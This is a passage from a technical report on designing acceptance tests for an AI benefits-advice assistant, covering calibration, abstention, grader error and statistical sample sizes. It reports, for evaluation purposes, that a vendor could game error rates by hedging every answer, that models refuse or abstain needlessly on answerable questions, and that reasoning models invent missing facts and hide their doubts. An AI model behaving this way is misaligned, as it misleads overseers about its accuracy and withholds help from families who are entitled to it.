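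| | Error limit and coverage floor | Penalty score | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency must choose | Two percentages | A threshold | A price for each outcome |
| Bid A | Fails | 0 | $8,000 |
| Bid B | Passes | 580 | $3,360 |
| Main weakness | Treats all passing systems alike | Hides the number of referrals | Invites argument over prices |
| Best suited to | Acceptance | Ranking bids | Ranking bids when errors differ in cost |

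An error limit with a coverage floor is the best basis for acceptance. Both sides can check it by counting, and the agency doesn't have to put a price on a family's lost benefits. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a similar approach, which minimizes a weighted cost while keeping the abstention rate below a set value. The drawback of fixed limits is that a system can fail by narrowly missing one, even if its total cost is low. For example, a system that answers 780 questions with 5 wrong fails the 80% floor, although it would cost the agency $2,160, well below Bid B.

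A penalty score gives that system an appropriate 730 points, so it is better for comparing bids. Vendors can also use the penalty, a single number, to decide how cautious to make their systems. But a system that answers 580 questions, all correctly, and refers the other 420 gets 580 points, the same as Bid B. An agency whose specialists can take only 150 referrals could not use that system, so the score needs to be combined with a minimum answer rate.

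If all errors have one price and all referrals another, expected cost ranks bids in the same order as the penalty score. Expected cost is worth the extra work when some errors do more harm than others. Telling an eligible family that it doesn't qualify may do far more harm than overstating a deduction by a few dollars, so the agency could price the first error at $400 and the second at $20. The formula can also include the vendor's fee. The agency should publish the prices in the solicitation, because a vendor that learns them after losing will probably dispute them.

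Costs are also a useful check on the percentages. For every 1,000 questions, a system that barely met the 5% error limit and the 80% minimum answer rate would give 40 wrong answers and refer 200 questions, at a cost of $4,800. That is $3,200 less than using specialists alone. If the vendor charges more than $3.20 a question, the agency could accept a system that passes the test and still lose money on it, so it should tighten the limits before inviting bids.

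## Measuring confidence and abstention in language models

A 90% confidence threshold works only if every answer comes with a confidence figure, and language models have no single measure of confidence. The vendor can ask the model to state a percentage, use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. These measures can differ widely for the same answer, so the contract must specify which one the test will score.

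| Signal | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Ordinary text replies | A few extra words per answer |
| Word probabilities | A model provider that releases them | Almost nothing |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Ordinary text replies | One full run per repeat |

### A percentage the model states

*ConfidenceBench* tested the confidence percentages that 15 models stated on 200 unpublished questions, including some that a model could only guess at, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Random guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, which nearly always stated a confidence either close to 25% or above 80%.

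A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7%. By the skill measure defined earlier, the volunteer improved on a base-rate forecast by about 50%, and Gemini by 28%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that raw calibration scores often favor the more accurate model. If two systems state 95% confidence on every answer, and one is 90% accurate and the other 80%, their calibration errors are 5 and 15 points. Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments. On those questions, the ranking often reversed. An agency could run the same check on the models in two bids.

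Buyers have more reason to be careful with cheaper products, which may run on small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### The probabilities of the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 40%. Multiplying them gives 36%, while their geometric mean, which doesn't penalize an answer for being long, is 60%. The contract therefore has to specify which formula to use. Both figures measure the probability of a particular wording, so two correct wordings of the same answer split the probability between them.

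*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities in five small open models. The average calibration error was 43 points for the stated percentages and 31 for the token probabilities. But the token probabilities depended heavily on the text before the answer. For the same answers, they averaged 15% after a bare question and 73% after a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability. The calibration error was about 31 points both times, because the token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the other prompt.

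Changing the prompt also raised the chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one, from 57% to 76%. The equivalent figure for stated percentages was 70%, so which signal looked better depended on the prompt.

Token probabilities can be poorly calibrated in models that reason at length before answering. Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 36 points in the token probabilities of one such model's final answers, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then wrote it down with high probability. These probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal in that test, so recalibrating them could have removed much of the error.

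Many buyers can't get these probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running software written for OpenAI's models on Claude, lists requests for them as "ignored". A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that they "are not supported with reasoning models". In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. An agency that wants these probabilities should have the vendor demonstrate that they are available with the exact model and settings in the bid.

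### Agreement among repeated answers

If a system gives the same answer in 18 of 20 runs, its agreement is 90%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the largest recent test of agreement as a sign of correctness, used 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On hard four-choice science questions, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement 77% of the time, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

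In a smaller check on Claude models, with ten answers per question, error rates at that level of agreement were 43% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus's answers agreed with each other most often, but Sonnet was more accurate. Benefits questions are probably easier, so error rates on them should be lower, but a system that misreads a rule may misread it the same way every time.

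Adding a second company's model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed. Chance would have produced about five matches.

Checking whether repeated answers agree is also expensive. If one answer costs 2 cents, 20 answers cost 40 cents, which is much less than an $8 referral but still multiplies the computing bill by 20. Ding found that stopping once the answers clearly agreed cut the average from 50 runs to about 20 without increasing errors. For free-text answers, a person or program must also decide whether different wordings mean the same thing.

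Ding also compared signals on 50 questions with one small model. Calibration error was 30 points for agreement and 32 for stated percentages, which were usable on only 39 of the questions. A combination of signals had an error of 13 points. The test was too small to show which signal is best, but none of them seems safe to use without correction.

The agency can let the vendor choose, combine and correct confidence signals as it likes, provided the system logs one final figure per answer and the vendor discloses and freezes the method before the test. The method includes the prompt, the formula, the number of repeats and any correction.

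### Six labels for a reply

The grader also needs rules for what counts as an answer. In the hard examples below, a retired client spends $60 a month on bus fares to a clinic, has no other medical costs, and may deduct only the part above $35.

| Label | Hard example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "She can deduct $25", with the wrong manual page cited | The result for the client is correct; the contract can set a separate rule for citations |
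| Wrong | "Yes, she can deduct the $60" | The fares do count, but the amount is too high |
| Justified abstention | Asked whether $500 from a client's brother is income, the system replies that it depends on whether he sends money regularly | The question lacks the deciding fact |
| Needless abstention | The system refers the bus-fare question, but its best answer in the log is "$25" | The withheld answer was right |
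| Policy refusal | Asked how a husband's immigration status affects the household's benefits, the system replies "Please ask a specialist" | It sounds unsure, but a vendor rule against immigration advice blocked the answer |
| Hedged non-answer | "Medical travel may be deductible in some circumstances" | It leaves the caseworker with nothing to act on |

Right and wrong replies count as answered, and the other four as unanswered. To separate a hedged answer from a hedged non-answer, the grader can cross out the caveats and check whether an answer remains. "Probably $25, but check the county manual" still gives an amount, so it is graded right or wrong. Research definitions of abstention can be much looser. The grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts expressions of high uncertainty, and even making assumptions, as abstention. Under that definition,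 a vendor could lower its measured error rate by adding caveats to every answer.

Hedged non-answers need their own label because they may not trigger a referral. The caseworker has to notice that the reply is empty.

Policy refusals are hard to identify from the reply alone, so the system should log the reason for each one. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals came on questions about a particular word in a well-known book, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A grader who mistook them for admissions of ignorance would have overstated the models' caution. Separate labels also let an agency restrict policy refusals without restricting abstention. GSA's dropped ban failed to separate the two.

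Flatly denying a question's premise differs from abstaining. If a new deduction took effect last month, "No such deduction exists" is a wrong answer, while "I can't find that deduction in the manual" is an abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions about material newer than their training data. The models denied the premise in 32.4% of replies without document search and in 13.8% after a single search.

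### Telling needless abstention from justified

The usual method is to rerun each question the system abstained on and force an answer. In the two-bid example, Bid B's system would get 50 of its 120 referred questions right, so the grader would label those 50 abstentions needless and the other 70 justified.

Those labels describe outcomes, and it would be a mistake to penalize the vendor for all 50. The forced answers were right 42% of the time, far below the agency's 90% threshold. The agency should worry if that figure exceeds 90%, because the system would then be withholding answers that are good enough to use.

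A model forced to answer can also be right by luck, since a pure guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. If the agency calls an abstention needless only when at least four of five forced answers are right, independent guesses would meet that threshold 19% of the time. But the agreement studies show that a model may repeat the same guess in all five runs, which would raise that rate.

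The instruction to answer can also change the system's behavior. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, a more cautious prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from about 12% to 82%. A forced answer may therefore differ from the one the system withheld. Logging the system's best answer during the original run, as suggested earlier for scoring, avoids this problem.

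The method does not work on questions that can't be answered from the facts given. Suppose whoever wrote the agency's answer key assumed that the brother's $500 was a regular payment, and so marked "yes" as correct. If a model sensibly asks for more facts and then answers "yes" when forced to choose, its request will look needless. Specialists should mark such questions as unanswerable before the test.

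### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, is the main public test of this kind. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total. The questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the facts from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

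The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Across the 20 models, recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, since versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. That model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports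 this pattern. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem much better at noticing missing evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. It included 12 questions without enough evidence to answer, and ran each three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs. Some of them also abstained on many questions they should have answered, as the last column shows for questions about recognizing features in images.

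| Model | Abstained when evidence was missing | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% |

Astra appears best in the middle column, but it made 95% of its abstentions on recognition questions without looking at an image. An agency that tested only unanswerable questions would miss this.

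On another test, removing the correct answer had little effect on how often models abstained. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average.

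The benefits agency should therefore include both kinds of question and score them separately. If 50 of its 1,000 questions have no answer, a perfect system would answer only 95%, so the coverage floor should apply to the other 950. Questions with false premises need a separate scoring rule. If a caseworker asks how much a client will get from a supplement that has ended, "Nothing, because it ended" is a correct answer, but Kirichenko and colleagues would count it as abstention because it points out the error.

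### Long answers and imperfect graders

A reply about a household's eligibility might make five claims, on income, rent, medical costs, a deadline and a form. Graders can split the reply into claims and check each one against the manual. If 100 replies contain 500 claims and 20 of those claims are wrong, the error rate per claim is 4%. The share of replies with a mistake is 20% if the errors fall in 20 different replies, but 4% if they all fall in four.

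The contract has to specify which error rate the limit applies to. For eligibility advice, the share of replies containing an error is the better choice, since one wrong claim can cause a family to lose its benefits. Only claims that affect eligibility, the benefit amount or a deadline should count. A confidence figure for the whole reply must then mean the chance that all those claims are right. If a reply makes five independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 86%.

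Graders make mistakes as well. Suppose a share θ of the answers is right, and the grader passes a share s of right answers and catches a share c of wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share that the grader will report as right, which in this notation is

measured share right = θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI grader passes 95% of right answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. Bid B gave 880 answers, of which 850 are right, so its selective error is 3.4%. The grader would mark only 92.4% of those answers right, so B's selective error would appear to be 7.6% and B would fail a 5% limit. Bid A's would appear to be 12.5% instead of 10%. The grader would overstate both systems' errors and understate the difference between them.

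The agency can reverse the formula if it knows s and c:

θ = (measured share right + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

To estimate them, specialists grade a sample of answers that the AI has also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a range that accounts for chance variation in both the test and that sample. The sample should cover both bids, because a grader may be harsher on one system's style. It is also wise to have specialists recheck every answer the AI marks wrong. For B, that would be about 67 answers, of which some 43 are actually right. To find the roughly six wrong answers that the AI marked right, specialists would also have to check the answers it passed.

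Human graders aren't perfect either, so two specialists could grade the sample independently and a third settle their disagreements.

Mistakes in spotting abstentions can matter just as much. *AbstentionBench* used a small 2024 model as its grader, which matched human labels 88% of the time. If a grader were right on 88% of B's 120 abstentions and 88% of B's 880 answers, it would report 211 abstentions. B's measured coverage would fall from 88% to 79%, just below an 80% floor. Having the system log whether it answered or abstained would prevent most of these errors.

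### Can vendors supply calibrated confidence?

The best evidence that they can comes from Damani and colleagues' training method, described earlier, which subtracts a Brier score from the model's reward for a right answer. The researchers also tested an alternative that takes less compute, in which a second model learns to predict when the first one is right. The table shows results on the kind of question used in training and average results across six unfamiliar datasets.

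| | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37 points | 63.0% | 46 points | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training plus a second model | 7 points | 63.0% | 24 points | 53.9% |
| Calibration term in the reward | 3 points | 62.1% | 21 points | 56.2% |

Accuracy was less than one percentage point lower on familiar questions and slightly higher on unfamiliar ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 26 points to 10, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. One variant, which was first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, reduced calibration error to 8 points, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training.

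The calibration term also raises running costs by making replies longer. On familiar questions, the model trained with it used 249 tokens per reply, compared with 92 after ordinary training, because it explained its uncertainty before giving a figure. Without the explanation, it used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 9 points. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, with no extra training, reduced its error only from 37 points to 34.

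Later papers report similar results. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards calibrated confidence in the reasoning that leads to an answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined stated percentages with agreement among repeated answers, and extra training cut the calibration error from 18 points to 10 on familiar questions and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain when a question had missing facts and to explain what was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models that had no such training.

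A vendor that resells another company's model usually can't change that model's training, but it can add the second model. An error of 21 to 24 points on unfamiliar questions would still be far too high for a 90% threshold. The agency should therefore give bidders a few hundred graded questions from its own caseload to calibrate on, and keep those questions out of the sealed test set.

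## Designing the acceptance test: cases, sample size and pass rule

An acceptance test uses a sample of cases to predict how a system will do on new cases. An unrepresentative sample or a faulty answer key can make the prediction wrong, and so can chance if the sample is small.

### Choosing and sealing the cases

The agency should first write down the population, meaning all the cases the result has to hold for. For the benefits assistant, this might be every question about food-benefit eligibility that caseworkers sent to the policy specialists in the past 12 months. A year is better than a month because some questions, such as those about heating bills, are seasonal. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) sets a similar condition for safety-critical engineering work, where a statistical guarantee covers only a declared population and one fixed version of the system.

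The questions in the specialists' inbox are probably harder than those the assistant will get, because caseworkers answer many easy ones themselves. A few offices could log every question for a month to find out the real mix of easy and hard ones.

Software should draw the cases at random, since people who choose by hand tend to pick memorable ones. Staff then remove names and other personal details without changing the facts that decide the case.

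If 30% of the caseload is complex, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 300 complex cases. The agency can draw extra complex cases if the contract fixes the weights for combining the results. Suppose a system gives 500 answers on routine cases and 500 on complex ones, and gets 2% of the routine ones and 8% of the complex ones wrong. The unweighted error rate is 5%, but if 70% of answers in service are on routine cases, the weighted rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.8%. The weighted rate needs its own confidence bound, because the simple formulas below assume an unweighted random sample.

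The agency then seals the set so that the vendor can't prepare for particular questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started testing models on blind data too, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Bidders still need some graded questions to calibrate on. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust a system and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, but it calls this a rule of thumb and notes that absolute numbers matter more. If the agency had 1,280 graded questions, even a 30% share would leave only 384 for the test, which is too few for most of the purposes below. It would be better to give bidders 300 and keep 980 sealed for the test.

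### Fixing the answers

Two specialists should answer each question separately before any system does, noting the manual page and the date of the rule they applied. A third specialist settles disagreements. If all three read the rule differently, the agency should drop the question or mark it as unanswerable, and must do so before the test.

Errors in the answer key do the most harm to good vendors. If a system's true selective error is 3% and the key is wrong on 2% of questions, the system's measured error will be close to 5%. Under the stricter of the two pass rules below, its chance of passing would fall from 90% to about 6%.

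The review will miss some marking mistakes, so the contract should give the vendor a short period, perhaps ten working days, to challenge marks by citing the manual. The reviewers should rule on each challenge without knowing which system gave the answer, and any correction should apply to every bidder. Vendors will challenge only the marks that went against them, so the reviewers still need the earlier check on answers that passed.

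Results from several systems can help find bad questions. NIST's *New Report* summarizes work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who used the scores of 22 language models to estimate how difficult each question was. A question that looks easy but turns out to be very difficult is worth rechecking. An agency with two bidders could start with questions that both systems got wrong in the same way, although models share enough mistakes that a matching error doesn't prove the answer key is wrong.

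### Two ways to be wrong

A bad system can pass a test through luck, which harms the agency, and a good system can fail through bad luck, which harms the vendor. Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect a few parts from each batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual solution. The two sides agree on the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defects that still passes, c. If each item has probability p of being defective, the chance of passing is

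P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to c

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For the benefits assistant, the items are answered cases, the defects are wrong answers, and p is the true selective error.

By convention, a good batch has a 5% chance of failing and a bad one has a 10% chance of passing. *7 CFR Part 43*, the American federal sampling standards, also sets the supplier's risk, which is the chance that a good batch fails, at a nominal 5%. An agency whose clients could lose their food benefits has good reason to reverse these figures, so that a good batch has a 10% chance of failing and a bad one has a 5% chance of passing.

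The buyer should also be wary of copying a sampling plan from published tables. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) examined the tables in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches. At some of the small sample sizes in those tables, a batch that only just passed was almost certain to be outside the quality limit.

### From 59 cases to 832

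The smallest useful test allows no errors. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting n answers right in a row, and that chance first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 right answers out of 59 support the claim, at 95% confidence, that selective error is at most 5%. Stricter limits need many more cases. Tan gives 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A good system will usually fail such a test. If its true error rate is 3%, its chance of getting all 59 answers right is 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%.

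To pass that system nine times in ten, while passing a 5% system at most one time in twenty, the agency needs a larger sample and must allow some errors. The normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)]² ≈ 833

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard multipliers for risks of 5% and 10%. The exact formula gives almost the same result, 832 answered cases with at most 31 errors. At 85% coverage, the agency needs about 980 questions to get 832 answers. It should seal a few more, because the number of answers will vary by chance.

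The required sample size depends heavily on how far the system's true error rate is below the limit. If that rate is 2%, a little over 300 answered cases are enough, but if it is 4%, the agency needs about 3,700.

### Measured error or upper bound

A contract could set the pass rule as "the measured error is at most 5%" or as "the upper 95% confidence bound on the error is at most 5%". The upper bound is the highest true error rate at which a system would still do at least as well as it did in at least 5% of tests. On 832 answered cases, the measured-error rule allows 41 errors and the upper-bound rule allows 31. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule and under the 59-case test.

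| True selective error | No errors in 59 | Measured error at most 5% (41 of 832) | Upper bound at most 5% (31 of 832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 17% | Over 99% | 90% |
| 4% | 9% | 92% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 6% | 3% | 11% | Under 1% |

The measured-error rule favors the vendor, and smaller tests make it more lenient towards bad systems. With only 100 answered cases, a system with a true error of 8% would pass 18% of the time. The upper-bound rule favors the agency, since a system with a true error of 4% complies with the limit but fails the test more than half the time. Under this rule, the vendor has a reason to want a large test, because a good system is more likely to fail a small one.

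An agency should be especially careful with a rule that rejects a system only if the *lower* bound on its error rate is above 5%. This rule would pass a system with 52 errors in 832 answers, a measured error rate of 6.25%, even though it sounds as rigorous as a rule based on the upper bound.

The contract can state the upper-bound rule as a maximum number of errors, such as 31 if the system answers 832 to 854 cases and 32 if it answers 855 to 877. Bid B made 30 errors in 880 answers, an error rate of 3.4% with an upper bound of 4.6%, so it passes. The pass was partly luck, because a system with a true error rate of 3.4% would fail about one such test in four. With 3 errors in 88 answers, the measured rate would be the same but the upper bound would be 8.6%.

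The test also needs a lower bound on coverage. Tan observes that research on selective systems usually maximizes or reports coverage but doesn't guarantee it together with an error limit. On 980 questions, about 805 answers would show that true coverage is at least 80%, and a system with true coverage of 85% would almost always reach that number. The vendor must fix its confidence threshold before the test, because choosing it after seeing the results invalidates the bounds on both error and coverage.

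### What extra strata cost

A system can meet an overall error limit and still have a high error rate on complex cases. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), on the accuracy rules of the EU AI Act, treats the choice of a limit as a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, and asks whether a system should meet the limit for every relevant subgroup. If the agency requires this, it will have to pay for a much larger test.

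Each stratum needs its own sample, and each sample must be larger than 832 because a system that has to pass several tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of four tests passes all four only 66% of the time. The table gives approximate sizes for a system with a true error of 3% in every stratum and a 90% chance of passing overall. The cost is based on paying two specialists $8 each per question to write the answer key.

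| Strata that must each meet the 5% limit | Answered cases per stratum | Questions in total, at 85% coverage | Cost of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832 | 980 | $15,680 |
| 2 | 1,015 | 2,390 | $38,240 |
| 4 | 1,190 | 5,600 | $89,600 |

A looser error limit for complex cases is much cheaper to test. If the agency allows 10% error on complex cases and the system's true error rate on them is 6%, a test with about 400 answered complex cases gives the system a 90% chance of passing. An agency with a small budget could therefore apply a 5% limit to the whole caseload and a 10% limit to complex cases.

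### Testing a calibration claim

Skill, the recommended calibration measure, compares a system's Brier score with that of a base-rate forecast. To find out how much of the improvement could be luck, a tester scores every question both ways and takes the difference. The 95% confidence interval is

average difference ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

The earlier system, which states 95% confidence on 800 questions and 45% on 200, improves on the base-rate forecast by 0.040 on average, with s = 0.19. With 1,000 questions, the interval runs from 0.028 to 0.052. With 100 questions and the same average and s, it runs from 0.002 to 0.078, so the system might be barely better than one that states the same confidence every time.

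The agency can also test for a minimum skill, such as 20%. It multiplies the base-rate score by 0.8 before subtracting the system's score, and passes the system if the lower 95% bound of the average difference is above zero. This system has a skill of 31% and would pass a 1,000-question test about 87% of the time.

Checks within confidence bands are much weaker because each band contains fewer answers. Suppose a system states about 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct answers runs from 82% to 95%, so the result doesn't rule out perfect calibration. If the system got 900 right out of 1,000, the interval would be 88% to 92%, and the overconfidence would be clear. Checking ten bands also makes false alarms more likely, since even a calibrated system has about a 40% chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals will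 miss the stated figure. Using 99.5% intervals reduces that chance to about 5%.

A vendor's test that "found no significant miscalibration" does not show that a system is well calibrated if the sample was small, because the test would probably have missed even serious miscalibration. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

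The usual statistical tests have the same problem. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test compares the expected and actual number of right answers in each band, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reports satisfactory results with more than 400 cases. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) introduces a more cautious version, which needed more than 2,000 cases to reliably detect the errors simulated in the study. These minimums differ partly because the studies tested for different kinds of error, so neither is a safe sample size for every contract.

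The contract should instead make the vendor show that the calibration error is small, just as the upper-bound rule does for wrong answers. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on calibration error that hold for finite samples. Any such bound requires an assumption about how accuracy changes with confidence. It is enough to assume that answers with higher stated confidence are at least as likely to be right. Where that is doubtful, the vendor can add a little random noise to the confidence figures, which smooths the relationship between confidence and accuracy and hardly affects performance.

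*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) offers another measure that a buyer can test against a maximum error. For each range of stated confidence, the tester subtracts confidence from outcome for every answer in the range, adds up the differences and divides by the number of all answers in the test. The measure is the largest result for any range, ignoring its sign. In the earlier table of bins, the system was 10 points overconfident on the 300 answers between 60% and 80%, which gives 300 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 3 points for that range. Because the measure covers all possible ranges, the vendor can't improve the figure by choosing convenient bins. However, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

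### Repeated runs and related questions

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each question five times and counting the replies as five separate cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

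design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the average number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. If a tester runs 196 questions five times each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 980 replies are worth only about 233 cases.

Related questions cause the same problem. Suppose the 980 sealed questions test 245 rules, with four questions per rule. A system that misreads one rule may get all four wrong. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, and the test gives about as much information as 516 independent questions. The agency could make up for this by using around 1,860 questions or by drawing fewer per rule. The usual correction also needs enough groups to work, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50.

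Small tests also need exact methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. If the 59-case test produces no errors, for example, the approximation gives an interval of 0% to 0%, although the true error rate could easily be 4%. Of the methods the paper tested on related groups of questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

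Repeated runs are still useful because they cost a few cents, while the answer key alone for a new question costs $16. With ρ at 0.8, running all 980 questions five times and averaging the results gives about the same precision as running 1,170 questions once. The contract must then specify the average, since a vendor would rather report its best run. The tester must also calculate the bound from each question's average.

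The right interval also depends on what the agency wants to know. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the test. Two systems can differ clearly on the test questions without differing clearly across that population. The agency cares about future questions, so it should ask for the wider interval and check which one a vendor has quoted.

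### Stopping early

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions is chosen in advance. An agency that tries to save money by stopping the test as soon as the results look conclusive therefore can't rely on such an interval.

A vendor can show with 95% confidence that its system's error rate is below 5% if the system makes no errors in 59 answers, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass each test, taken alone, at most 5% of the time. If the vendor can stop as soon as it passes one of the three, that chance rises to 9%.

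A two-stage plan sets the rules for both stages in advance. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single-stage plan, which inspects 134 items and allows up to three defects, with a two-stage plan that inspects 88 items first. The two-stage plan accepts the batch if it finds at most one defect and rejects it if it finds four or more. If it finds two or three, the inspector checks another 88 items and accepts the batch if the total is at most four. Both plans accept a batch with 5% defects about 8% of the time, but the two-stage plan inspects fewer items on average.

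The agency can check after every answer by keeping a running score that starts at 1. A right answer multiplies the score by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. The system passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.1.

If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20, no matter when the agency checks. By similar reasoning, a system with a true error rate of 3% has at most a 10% chance of failing. That system needs a little over 500 answered cases on average, compared with 832 in the fixed test. Even a perfect system needs 144 right answers to pass. Some runs take very long, so the contract should set a maximum number of cases and specify what happens if the test reaches it without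 a result.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use the same inequality to compare systems. Their method uses the difference between systems' scores on the same question, which cancels out the question's difficulty. With groups of 15 models, it needed 35% to 54% fewer questions than an earlier sequential method to decide whether a particular model belonged in the top few. An agency with many bidders could use it to draw up a shortlist, but the test may never reach a decision if two bids are almost equal at the cutoff.

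Early stopping saves the benefits agency less than these figures suggest, because the specialists must write the whole answer key before the test begins. The agency still saves the cost of running and grading the remaining questions, and it can keep those questions sealed for a later check. The questions must come in random order, or a bad system could pass because the first ones were easy.

### What official guidance covers

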